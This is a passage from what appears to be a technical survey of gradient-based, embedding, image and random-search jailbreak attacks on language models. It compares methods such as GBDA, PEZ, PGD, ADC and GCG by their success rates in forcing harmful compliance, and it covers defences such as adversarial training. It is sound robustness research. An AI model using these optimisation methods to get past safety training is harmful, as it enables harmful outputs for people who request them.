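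Like the box of allowed images, the simplex is convex, so the nearest point is unique. To find it, a program subtracts the same number from every weight and replaces negative results with 0, choosing the number so that the remaining weights add up to 1. Suppose a gradient step leaves the weights of *red*, *blue*, *green* and *grey* at 0.8, 0.5, 0.05 and −0.1. Subtracting 0.15 gives 0.65 and 0.35 for the first two and negative numbers for the others, which become 0. The slowest step is sorting the weights, which takes little time compared with running the model.

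Projected gradient descent therefore works on mixtures much as it does on images. The last step is harder because the attacker can submit only single tokens, which are the corners of the simplex. They have to replace each mixture with one token, usually the one with the largest weight.

This step can undo the optimisation. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss at embedding $e$ is $e^2$. If the second token has weight $p$, the mixture's embedding is $2p - 1$. An even mixture has embedding 0 and loss 0, while each real token has loss 1. Gradient descent moves towards the even mixture from any starting point, including either token. It solves the relaxed problem correctly, but the solution gives no basis for choosing between the tokens.

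The lowest loss over mixtures is never higher than the lowest loss over token strings, because every string is also a mixture. The attacker doesn't know how large the gap between the two is.

### Sampling with Gumbel noise

GBDA, the 2021 attack by Guo and colleagues, treats the weights as probabilities and searches for a distribution whose randomly drawn strings have a low average loss. This removes the false minimum in the example, because every draw is −1 or +1 and the average loss is 1 whatever the weights. In longer strings, the average loss is linear in the weights at any one position, so a mixture there can never have a lower average loss than the best of its tokens.

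But drawing a token is an abrupt choice, which gives no usable gradient. GBDA replaces it with a smooth approximation. Each token has a score $\theta_j$, to which the attack adds a random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution before computing

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}.$$

When Gumbel noise is added to the scores, the token with the highest noisy score is a random draw with exactly the probabilities that the original scores define. The temperature $T$ controls how close the vector comes to that single token. Suppose two noisy scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss in the two-token example is 0.21. At 0.1, the larger weight is 0.99995 and the loss is almost 1, about the same as for a real token. A low temperature thus gives realistic losses, but it makes the gradient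 tiny for most draws because a small change in the scores hardly affects the weights.

GBDA worked well against the text classifiers of its time. BERT, an early language model, sorted news items with 95.1% accuracy before the attack and 2.5% after it. Guo and colleagues drew texts from the distribution until one fooled the classifier or they reached a limit. Fooling a classifier was easier than attacking a chat model because any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker did not have to make the model produce a particular sentence.

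### Gradients at the rounded point

PEZ, by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps a free vector for each position instead of a mixture, but the model never reads it. At every step, the method rounds the vector to the nearest token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the free vector:

$$e^{t+1} = e^t - \gamma\, \nabla \text{loss}\big(\text{round}(e^t)\big).$$

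Small steps can therefore add up. In the earlier example, the gradient at *blue*, (1, 1), was (−0.5, 0.2). With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.5, each step moves the free vector by (0.25, −0.1). After five steps the vector is at (2.25, 0.5), nearer to *red* than to any other token, so PEZ computes its next gradient at *red*. An attack that rounded the vector after every step would have returned to *blue* each time.

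PEZ has no gap between the loss it optimises and the loss of the final prompt, because it computes every loss on a string of real tokens. Its weakness is that it switches from *blue* to *red* using the gradient alone, whereas GCG would first compute the exact loss with *red* in place.

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ largely to find prompts for image generators, and it succeeded at this. On one collection of pictures, its eight-token prompts produced images with an average similarity of 0.697 to the originals, compared with 0.707 for a specialised tool that wrote prompts of about 77 tokens. Image generation tolerates small errors in the prompt because the resulting picture is still similar, but a small error in a jailbreak may lead to a refusal.

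### Near zero on chat models

In the 2023 comparison by Zou and colleagues, GBDA and PEZ did badly even when any answer that complied with a harmful request counted as a success. GBDA succeeded on 4% of requests to Vicuna and PEZ on 11%. Both scored 0% on Llama-2.

*HarmBench* (2024) compared many attacks on a larger set of requests and also submitted the requests without any added string.

| Model | PEZ | GBDA | GCG | Request alone |
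|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.8% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 19.8% | 19.0% | 65.5% | 24.3% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 32.3% | 29.8% | 61.5% | 18.8% |

On Vicuna, a request was less likely to get a harmful answer with the optimised string added than without it. On Baichuan 2, the strings made harmful answers more likely, but GCG's strings had about three times the effect.

### Rounding one token at a time

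Both experiments rounded all positions at once. The valley-shaped loss from the previous section shows why this is risky. Its continuous minimum was at (0.5, 0.5), but only the strings 00 and 11 had a low loss. If the attacker first fixes one position at 1 and then optimises the other again, the second value moves to 0.96, which rounds to 1 and gives one of the two low-loss strings.

Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, used this idea in an attack called MANGO. It optimises the mixtures, chooses the position whose weights are most spread out, and shortlists a few tokens for it, favouring those that already have a large weight or lie in the direction that lowers the loss. MANGO tests each shortlisted token with a forward pass, permanently fixes the best one, and optimises the remaining positions again. It starts with the position whose weights are most spread out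 because rounding does the most damage there, and the other positions can still be adjusted afterwards.

Gaiński and Bałazy compared MANGO on BERT classifiers with a naive version that rounded everything at once. The naive version reached the lowest loss before rounding, but its loss rose sharply afterwards. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each attack on 1,000 texts per task, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

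| Task | Rounding all at once | GBDA | MANGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |

Rounding gradually beat rounding all at once on every task, but GBDA beat both on Yelp reviews. MANGO repeats the optimisation after fixing each token, so it needs more queries for longer strings.

### Projected gradient descent with an entropy limit

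Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, returned to the method used on images. Their attack changes the weights directly and projects twice after each step. If $X$ holds the weights, with one row per position, the update is

$$X^{t+1} = \Pi_{\text{entropy}}\Big(\Pi_{\text{simplex}}\big(X^t - \alpha\, \nabla \text{loss}(X^t)\big)\Big).$$

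The first projection returns each row to the simplex. The second sharpens rows that are too spread out, as measured by the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2$. This form of entropy is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many.

Suppose $k$ tokens have positive weight, and let $c$ be the even mixture of those tokens. A mixture of them has Gini index $G$ exactly when its distance from $c$ is

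$$R = \sqrt{1 - G - 1/k}.$$

To bring the index down to $G$, the attack moves the mixture directly away from $c$ until it reaches that distance, then projects onto the simplex again if necessary. With a target of 0.32, the mixture of 0.65 *red* and 0.35 *blue* becomes 0.8 *red* and 0.2 *blue*. (The paper's pseudocode prints the comparison between the two distances the other way round, which would leave spread-out mixtures alone. This looks like a misprint.)

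The timing of this pressure matters. In the two-token example, adding $\lambda$ times the Gini index to the loss gives

$$(2p-1)^2 + 2\lambda\, p(1-p) = 1 - (4 - 2\lambda)\, p(1-p).$$

The even mixture remains the minimum while $\lambda$ is below 2, after which the two tokens become the minima. Weak pressure therefore does not close the gap, but strong pressure at the start would push each position towards whichever token happened to have the most weight. Geisler and colleagues increase the pressure gradually at first and later vary it in cycles.

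After every step, the attack also picks the highest-weighted token at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting string, and saves the best string so far. The mixtures therefore only need to pass near a good string, not settle on it. If the best loss doesn't improve for a while, the search restarts from the saved string.

On Vicuna 1.3, they measured success after 60 seconds per request.

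| Attack | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on mixtures | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

On this model and two Falcon models, PGD achieved the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. The times for PGD are averages from running 25 requests in parallel, and memory limits restricted GCG to at most 256 candidates per step instead of 512. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations of PGD and chose among them using 50 of the 100 test requests. They tuned GBDA at least as extensively, so poor tuning alone doesn't explain why GBDA did worse than PGD here.

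The entropy projection may not explain the improvement over GBDA either. The average loss was 0.092 without the projection and a second addition, which lets the string change length, and 0.078 with both. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty of the measurements. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from optimising the weights directly.

### Multiplying the weights

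Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the weights instead of adding to them. If $g_j$ is the gradient for token $j$, the update is

$$\pi_j^{t+1} = \frac{\pi_j^t\, e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \pi_v^t\, e^{-\eta g_v}}.$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient is (1, −1, 0) and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, the new weights are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The weights always stay positive and add up to 1, so the method needs no sorting or clipping.

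In exact arithmetic, no weight reaches 0, and the update does not force a choice between tokens. Biswas and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position and make it a hundred times stronger over the run. They also add an entropy term, but as written it rewards spread-out mixtures, which works against the penalty. On Llama-2, the largest weights rose markedly with both terms, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

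The paper proves that the basic update converges to a critical point of a smooth loss. This doesn't help with rounding, since the even mixture in the two-token example is itself a critical point. The proof also doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which adds the Adam optimiser.

Those experiments compared four methods on 200 requests, 50 from each of four collections. All four methods used 20 tokens and the same number of steps, and two separate models had to judge an answer harmful for the attack to count as a success. In the table, "Free embeddings" means gradient descent on embeddings followed by rounding to the nearest token.

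| Model | GCG | PGD on mixtures | Free embeddings | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 47.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT 7B | 43.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 45.5% |

Exponentiated gradient descent performed best on every model, but its lead over GCG was convincing only on Llama-2 and Mistral, where it was about two standard errors. Giving both methods the same number of steps also favours GCG, which tests hundreds of candidates per step and took far longer to run. The PGD figures are less certain because Biswas and colleagues had to implement the method themselves from the description by Geisler and colleagues.

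The team then searched for a single string that would work on all 50 requests in a collection. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) reports that these shared strings succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 31.5% for strings optimised separately for each request. In one collection, the shared string worked on 30 requests and the separate strings on only 15. Each separate search could in principle have found the shared string, so those searches missed many available successes. Strings optimised on Llama-2 or Vicuna also worked on about a fifth of requests to GPT-3.5, but had limited success on GPT-4o mini and several Claude models.

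### Three reward models, three outcomes

Attackers can also use mixtures against models that give scores instead of answers. A process reward model rates the steps of a written solution, and developers use the ratings to train language models to reason. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for tokens that would raise the ratings of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used Gumbel noise, as GBDA does, and added an entropy penalty that grew a thousandfold over 1,000 steps. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the eight solutions used in the search.

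| Reward model | No added tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.658 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

The attack worked very well on the smallest model, and the same 100 tokens also raised the average rating that model gave eight solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The attack barely helped on the larger Skywork model, and it lowered the rating on the Qwen model.

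Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger Skywork model is harder to exploit because of its size. The Qwen model rates a solution by its worst step, so raising the rating of one step achieves little if another falls. Both explanations are plausible, but the search may also have been too weak. The paper reports one set of optimiser settings for all three models and no discrete search results to compare against.

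The Qwen model was certainly exploitable in another way. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model to maximise its ratings from the Qwen model, it learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and its ratings rose to 1.0. This doesn't prove that the token search missed a good string, because that search had to leave the flawed solution in place.

### A weak idea or poor settings?

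*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that mixtures can work on chat models. Its attack, ADC, limits how many tokens may share a position and tightens that limit only as the attack gets closer to its target. The limit is $e^m$, where $m$ is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. With three wrong predictions, about 20 tokens may share each position. With one, the average limit is 2.7, and with none, each position must hold a single token.

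ADC runs 16 searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps, which takes at most 93% of the computation of a full GCG run. On 520 requests to Llama-2, ADC succeeded on 96.2% and GCG on 53.8%. GBDA and PEZ had scored zero on the same model a year earlier.

The result depends heavily on the settings. ADC normally uses a momentum of 0.99. With 0.5, the success rate on Llama-2 fell to 27.7%, and without momentum it fell to 4.0%. A researcher who had only tried ADC without momentum could easily have concluded that mixtures don't work on this model.

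Hu and colleagues blame part of the earlier difficulty on the use of scores, as in GBDA. If $\pi_k$ is a token's weight and $g_k$ the gradient with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to its score is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \theta_k} = \pi_k \Big(g_k - \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j g_j\Big).$$

When a token's weight is close to 0, the gradient of its score is too, so the token can hardly regain weight. Updating the weights directly avoids this problem, as does exponentiated gradient descent, which in effect subtracts $\eta g_k$ from the score without scaling it by $\pi_k$.

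Attacks that use scores can still succeed. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) presents Soft-GCG, which combines scores with Gumbel noise much as GBDA does and lowers the temperature during the run. On Llama-2, it had a higher success rate than GCG and took 2.5 minutes rather than 81. It also uses Adam, which rescales the gradient of each score and may offset much of the problem that Hu and colleagues describe.

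That success rate is weak evidence, because Cakar and colleagues counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. By this measure, GCG succeeded on 76% of requests in another of their experiments, but two classifiers classified none of those answers as harmful. Soft-GCG's success rate also fell with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues did not run GCG on these models for comparison, so the 0% could reflect stronger safety training or a search that needed other settings. Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens may also make the optimisation harder.

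The zeros of 2023 were due more to those particular methods than to mixtures in general, but the gap between mixtures and tokens still causes trouble. When Llama-2 had to produce a given string exactly, ADC succeeded on 32.6% of the strings and GCG on 41.3%. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its steps are large. They then ran half as many parallel searches and, where these failed, continued from the best string with 100 steps of GCG. This raised success to 75.4%, with at most two thirds of GCG's usual computation. Mixtures can change every position at once, which helps early in a search, while exact tests of single replacements are better for the last improvements.

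Settings that work well on one model may also be useless on another. When Hu and colleagues allowed exactly three tokens per position throughout the search, the attack succeeded for 98.5% of requests to Vicuna but none of those to Llama-2.

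## Attacks that skip the vocabulary: images and embeddings

Researchers can test whether discrete tokens are what hinders an attacker by keeping the language model the same and changing only the kind of input. Many models accept images as well as text, and anyone with a model's weights can feed it vectors that match no token. In both cases the attacker can follow the gradient without having to convert the result back to tokens.

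### The same language model with a picture attached

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked three language models that had been extended to accept images. In Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, one network encodes the picture and another converts the result into vectors like those the language model uses for tokens. LLaMA Adapter instead feeds image information into the model's inner layers. Every step from the pixels to the output probabilities is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each colour value affects the token-forcing loss.

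The attack used ordinary projected gradient descent, starting from random pixels, with practically no limit on the change and at most 500 steps. It made every system tested, including both versions of Mini GPT-4, produce the chosen toxic phrase in 100% of cases. The changes were still small, with an average Euclidean length of 0.86 on LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 on the others. In an image with 150,000 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a length of 2.5 amounts to less than two brightness levels per value.

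Mini GPT-4 allows the most direct comparison with text attacks because its language model is Vicuna with unchanged weights. The text attacks of the time rarely worked on Vicuna, even though the target phrases came from the same collection. Vicuna could evidently still produce these phrases after safety training.

Continuous input alone may not explain the attack's success. Vicuna had learned to behave well in text conversations, but its training never included image vectors, so the attack may have worked partly because safety training did not cover that kind of input.

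### Free vectors in place of tokens

An attacker with the weights can skip the image and optimise embeddings directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, moving all the attacked embeddings at once, with no limit on how far. The model began its answer with the target text for every harmful request, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. A standard GCG run takes 256,000 forward passes, and it succeeded on 56% of requests to the same model in tests by Zou and colleagues. The two success rates measure different things, because the embedding attack only had to produce the opening of the answer, which the model sometimes repeated instead of continuing.

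*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a single freely optimised vector got Vicuna to comply with 99.4% of requests, counting a request as a success if the model complied at any point during the optimisation. On Llama-2, the success rate was 100% over all attempts, but 68.5% when counting only the first answer that began with the target.

The bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compared tokens and free vectors on the same objective, making a model answer English prompts in German. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, and adding it while the model writes pushes the model towards some behaviour. Akar searched for 20-position suffixes that would produce the same activations as adding a steering vector for German. One search used GCG's token replacements, with 250 steps and 512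 candidates per step. The other ran 150 steps of gradient descent on free vectors. The table shows the share of 30 prompts that got a German answer.

| Model | Strength of the steering vector | Free vectors | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 97% | 53% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1 | 93% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 70% | 97% |

At strength 1, free vectors did clearly better than the token search on Gemma, with 29 successes against 16. Their lead on Qwen, 28 against 24, could be due to chance. When Akar ran Gemma at higher numerical precision, the token search's success rate rose to 70%, so part of the gap on Gemma may come from the set-up or from luck. The difference in computation is much larger. If a backward pass takes as much work as two forward passes, the free vectors needed the equivalent of 450 forward passes and the token search about 128,000.

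At strength 2, tokens did better than free vectors on Qwen. With free vectors, the model often gave an empty answer, probably because the target activations were too extreme for it to turn into text. Free vectors reached a lower loss, but matching a faulty target more closely can make the result worse.

When the goal is a harmful answer, a low loss also does not always mean the attack succeeded. In their work on adaptive prompt embeddings, Li and colleagues ran several attacks on the same 520 requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two language models both judged it harmful.

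| Model | GCG | Free vectors added to the request | Request's own embeddings altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

The attack in the last column had an advantage because it made up to four attempts per request and changed its target text after each failure. The attack with added vectors is a fairer comparison with GCG. It beat GCG by 10 to 17 points on three models and did worse on Llama-3.2, where 82.7% of the answers it produced contained no refusal phrase but only 18.1% were harmful.

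### From a working vector to a working string

Carlini and colleagues took the success of their image attacks as evidence that text attacks would also succeed with a better search. They called this a conjecture, and it depends on several assumptions.

The model must be able to produce the unwanted output when only its input changes. The image and embedding attacks show that the models they were tried on can do this.

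An attack through text also requires a string of tokens that has a similar effect. Continuous attacks cannot show that such a string exists, because free vectors may put the model into internal states that no text produces. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 300 bits of information, while 20 free vectors of 4,096 numbers each, stored at 16 bits per number, hold 1.3 million bits.

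The single-vector attacks show that a working vector is weak evidence for a working token. If a working vector implied a working token, one extra token should be enough to break Vicuna on nearly every request, and an attacker could find it by trying the whole vocabulary.

Akar also tried to turn free vectors into text by replacing each one with the nearest token. None of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer, even though working suffixes existed for most prompts. At strength 2, the token search found them for 26 of the 30 prompts on Gemma and 29 on Qwen.

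Finally, the conjecture depends on the assumption that the earlier text attacks failed because they missed strings that would have worked. GCG later confirmed this for Vicuna by finding such strings for nearly every request, and functional homotopy did the same for Llama-2. If token searches fail on a newer model but an embedding attack succeeds, we still don't know whether a working string exists.

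### Pictures that become tokens

Some models turn pictures into tokens before passing them to the language model. An encoder computes a vector for each part of the picture, and the tokeniser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed table called a codebook. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with thermometer encoding.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, which represents each image as 1,024 tokens. They trained a small network to approximate the rounding step smoothly, so that gradients could pass through it. One version of the network gives the language model an unconstrained vector for each image token, and the other gives it a mixture of tokens, as in the relaxations used on text. They then optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests.

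| Shortcut | Success with the shortcut in place | Success with the real tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixtures of tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Rando and colleagues report that images succeeded on more requests than GCG's 63.8% and needed a little over a third of its computation. But this lead depended on the shortcut. An uploaded picture has to go through the real tokeniser, and there the best images did worse than GCG. Like optimised embeddings in text, the free vectors worked only if they weren't rounded.

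The mixtures also needed careful tuning. The small network put nearly all the weight on one token at each position, so the gradients for all other tokens nearly vanished. Rando and colleagues spread the weights by using a high temperature of 6, which gave the results in the table. At a temperature of 1, the success rate fell to 12.9% with the shortcut and to zero with the real tokeniser.

The images also transferred less well than text to LLaVA-1.6, a different vision model. Without any attack, 8.8% of the requests succeeded on LLaVA-1.6. Images optimised on Chameleon raised this only to 10.0%, while one of the GCG strings raised it to 41.3%. Perhaps the images exploited peculiarities of Chameleon's internal vectors, whereas text has to work through tokens that many models interpret in similar ways.

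Later attacks handled the rounding step more simply. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) ran the real tokeniser forwards, so the loss always came from real tokens. They then passed the gradient back through the rounding step unchanged, as if no rounding had taken place. With a limit of only 2/255, the attack reduced the average accuracy of classifiers using the tokeniser UniTok from 84.1% to 0%. With a limit of 4/255, it also made a language model that reads UniTok's tokens write sentences the attacker chose, such as a warning that financial markets were crashing. The paper gives examples of this but no success rate.

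PEZ handles rounding in text in much the same way and performed poorly on chat models. Image tokens seem to be more forgiving because neighbouring ones are nearly interchangeable. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this on LLaVA-Med, which answers questions about medical images. They compared an attack that pushes each vector just far enough to change its token with one that keeps pushing. Both changed nearly all the tokens, but 98% of the answers were still correct after the first attack and only 1% after the second, which moved the vectors about twice as far. Random noise changed 75% of the tokens and did not harm the answers.

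The test covered 99 cases and one tokeniser, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw something similar on another tokeniser, where even failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 tokens. So an attacker on images can pass through many neighbouring tokens in small steps. Pixels also give the attacker a continuous way to move all the tokens at once, which text does not. Gradient attacks work on these models even though the language model reads discrete tokens, which supports the view that text is harder to attack because of the distance between tokens rather than discreteness itself.

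### Continuous attacks in training

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by attacking it while it learns. The attacker tries to lower the loss, so the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss high even under attack:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}_\theta\big(e(x) + \delta\big)\Big].$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to them, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over requests. On its own, this objective would reward a model that refuses everything, so training must also include ordinary requests.

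Finding the inner minimum means running an attack, and the developer has to repeat it throughout training because the weights keep changing. Ten gradient steps on the embeddings take about as much compute as 30 forward passes, while a standard GCG run takes more than 8,000 times as much.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained language models against small shifts in the token embeddings and found that these models also better resisted text attacks, including GCG. *MixAT* (2025) defines continuous attacks in the same way, as shifts within a fixed distance of the token embeddings, and combines them with discrete attacks during training.

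It is not obvious why training on small embedding shifts should help against text attacks. The shifts are usually too small to reach another token, so a model trained only on them never sees a real adversarial string. Perhaps the training makes the model more likely to refuse in general. It may also flatten the loss around real tokens, which would make the gradient less useful for choosing replacement tokens. GCG would then fail more often even if just as many working strings existed. Adding discrete attacks to the training can provide examples that small shifts can't reach.

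Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured how far such training carries over for image tokenisers. They trained only UniTok's encoder, teaching it to give a perturbed image nearly the same vectors as the original. The attack used in training only moved the encoder's vectors, whereas the tests attacked the whole system. With perturbations limited to 2/255, the classifiers' average accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 65.1%, while their accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.1% to 77.8%. When a language model used the new tokeniser, without any training of its own, its accuracy on questions about attacked images rose from 10.0% to 47.1%, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

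Loughzali and colleagues were less successful with medical images. They tested six defences, including an adapted version of this training, but none protected against every kind of failure. Several stopped working once the attack was adapted to them.

Robustness has also carried over from text to images. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues applied them to Chameleon, training only on text. GCG's success rate fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. The image attacks' success rate fell from about 70% to 0% with mixtures and 3.8% with free vectors, even with the shortcut in place.

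These low figures are partly due to a weak search. Rando and colleagues also optimised a single image on 20 other requests, using free vectors, and it succeeded on 10.0% of the 80 test requests. The separate searches succeeded on only 3.8%, so they had missed images that worked. The defence did carry over to images, but probably less completely than the separate searches suggest.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic estimate

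Continuous attacks can also stand in for text attacks when researchers want to measure robustness. Let $e$ range over all sequences of $L$ vectors, and let $x_{\text{found}}$ be the best string that a token search has found. Since token strings are a subset of these sequences,

$$\min_{e}\ \text{loss}(e)\ \le\ \min_{x \in S_{\text{text}}} \text{loss}(x)\ \le\ \text{loss}(x_{\text{found}}).$$

An evaluator wants to know the middle term. The token search on the right can overestimate robustness, because a better string may exist. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that token searches do overestimate it. They point out that handwritten jailbreaks still outperformed automated attacks, which often fell well short of 100% success even on undefended models.

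The term on the left is a pessimistic estimate, because no string can do better than the best vectors. In practice, gradient descent may miss the lowest loss, so a failed embedding attack does not prove that no string works. The inequality is also guaranteed only if the vectors can take any value. If an evaluator allows only small shifts around the original text, nearly all other strings lie outside the permitted region, and the result does not bound the loss they could reach.

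The two estimates can be too far apart to be useful. In the 2023 results for Llama-2, they were 56% and 100%, which leaves a wide range for the true figure. If an embedding attack succeeds every time on every model, evaluators also can't use it to determine which models are harder to attack with text.

For models with public weights, the pessimistic estimate can describe a real threat, because anyone who runs such a model can feed it vectors directly. Schwinn and colleagues studied embedding attacks in 2024 for this reason. They also used the attacks to recover information that had supposedly been removed from models. The aim there is to find out whether a model still contains the information, not whether a particular string reveals it.

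In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) measured how well embedding attacks predict the success of text attacks. They ran six text attacks, including GCG, on 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any of the 727 resulting prompts worked. The text attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, and the embedding attack took about 5. Models more vulnerable to the embedding attack were generally more vulnerable to the text attacks, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87.

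But submitting each request unchanged, which took about a second, ranked the models even better. Across model families, this test's rank correlation with the text attacks was 0.94, and no other quick test exceeded 0.90. Embedding attacks gave a better ranking only with fewer than 50 requests. Robust models rarely comply with a plain request, so in a small sample several of them may tie at zero.

Plain requests involve no search, so the agreement between embedding attacks and text attacks may largely reflect how readily each model complies in general. Many of the models were also variants of the same Llama 3 model, and nearly all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. An embedding attack can therefore help an evaluator choose between similar models, but the evaluator cannot tell from its success rate how many requests have a working string.

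## Random edits and rewrites proposed by a language model

Most automated attacks on text run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next candidates. GCG uses the gradient only in the first step, so an attacker can run the loop without a gradient by proposing candidates in another way, such as changing tokens at random or having a language model write new prompts.

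### One draw in a million or one in a hundred

A search's proposal distribution is the rule it uses to draw its next candidates. GCG's distribution gives equal probability to each of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps and zero to every other string.

Suppose each draw independently has a probability $p$ of being a working input. The expected number of draws $E$ includes the first draw, plus another $E$ if that draw fails, so $E = 1 + (1-p)E$ and therefore

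$$E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$, the attacker needs a million draws on average, and the 256,000 evaluations of a standard GCG run would find a working input only 23% of the time. With $p = 10^{-2}$, the average is 100 draws, and 300 draws succeed 95% of the time. A better proposal distribution can therefore shorten the search far more than a faster computer can, even if each draw takes more computation.

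*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the same calculation. The chance that at least one of $N$ draws works is $1 - (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the probability that the proposal distribution assigns to working prompts, so if $p$ is zero, the chance remains zero however many draws are made.

A search that scores partial progress can work with much weaker proposals. Suppose a working string is 50 improvements away, and one random edit in a thousand makes the next improvement. The search then takes about 50,000 edits. A single draw that had to make all 50 improvements at once would succeed with probability $10^{-150}$.

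### Random edits guided by one probability

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an attack that adds 25 tokens to the prompt, then replaces a few neighbouring tokens among them at a random position. It keeps the change if the answer becomes more likely to begin with a chosen token such as "Sure", and it tries up to 10,000 such changes. The attacker needs only the model's output probabilities, which OpenAI's interface provided at the time for the 20 most likely tokens.

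The attack succeeded on nearly every request, but only partly because of random edits. Andriushchenko and colleagues also placed each request in a template, a prepared text with rules for how the model should answer. They had improved these rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also used self-transfer, in which the search on a difficult request starts from the tokens that worked on an easier one. The table shows success rates on 50 requests.

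| Model | Template alone | Template and random search | Template, random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

The template alone succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The standard template never succeeded on GPT-4o, and adding random search helped little. A rewritten template succeeded 72% of the time without search, and adding search and self-transfer raised the success rate to 100%.

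The template mattered even more on R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG. With the standard template, the full attack succeeded on only 12% of requests, even with thousands of edits. A different template, which changed the prompt's layout and included an example for the model to imitate, reached 90% before any search. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts in which a request is followed by an adversarial string.

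A good template starts the search where small edits are likely to help. People wrote these templates and adapted them to particular models, so the high success rates are weak evidence of what random edits could achieve alone.
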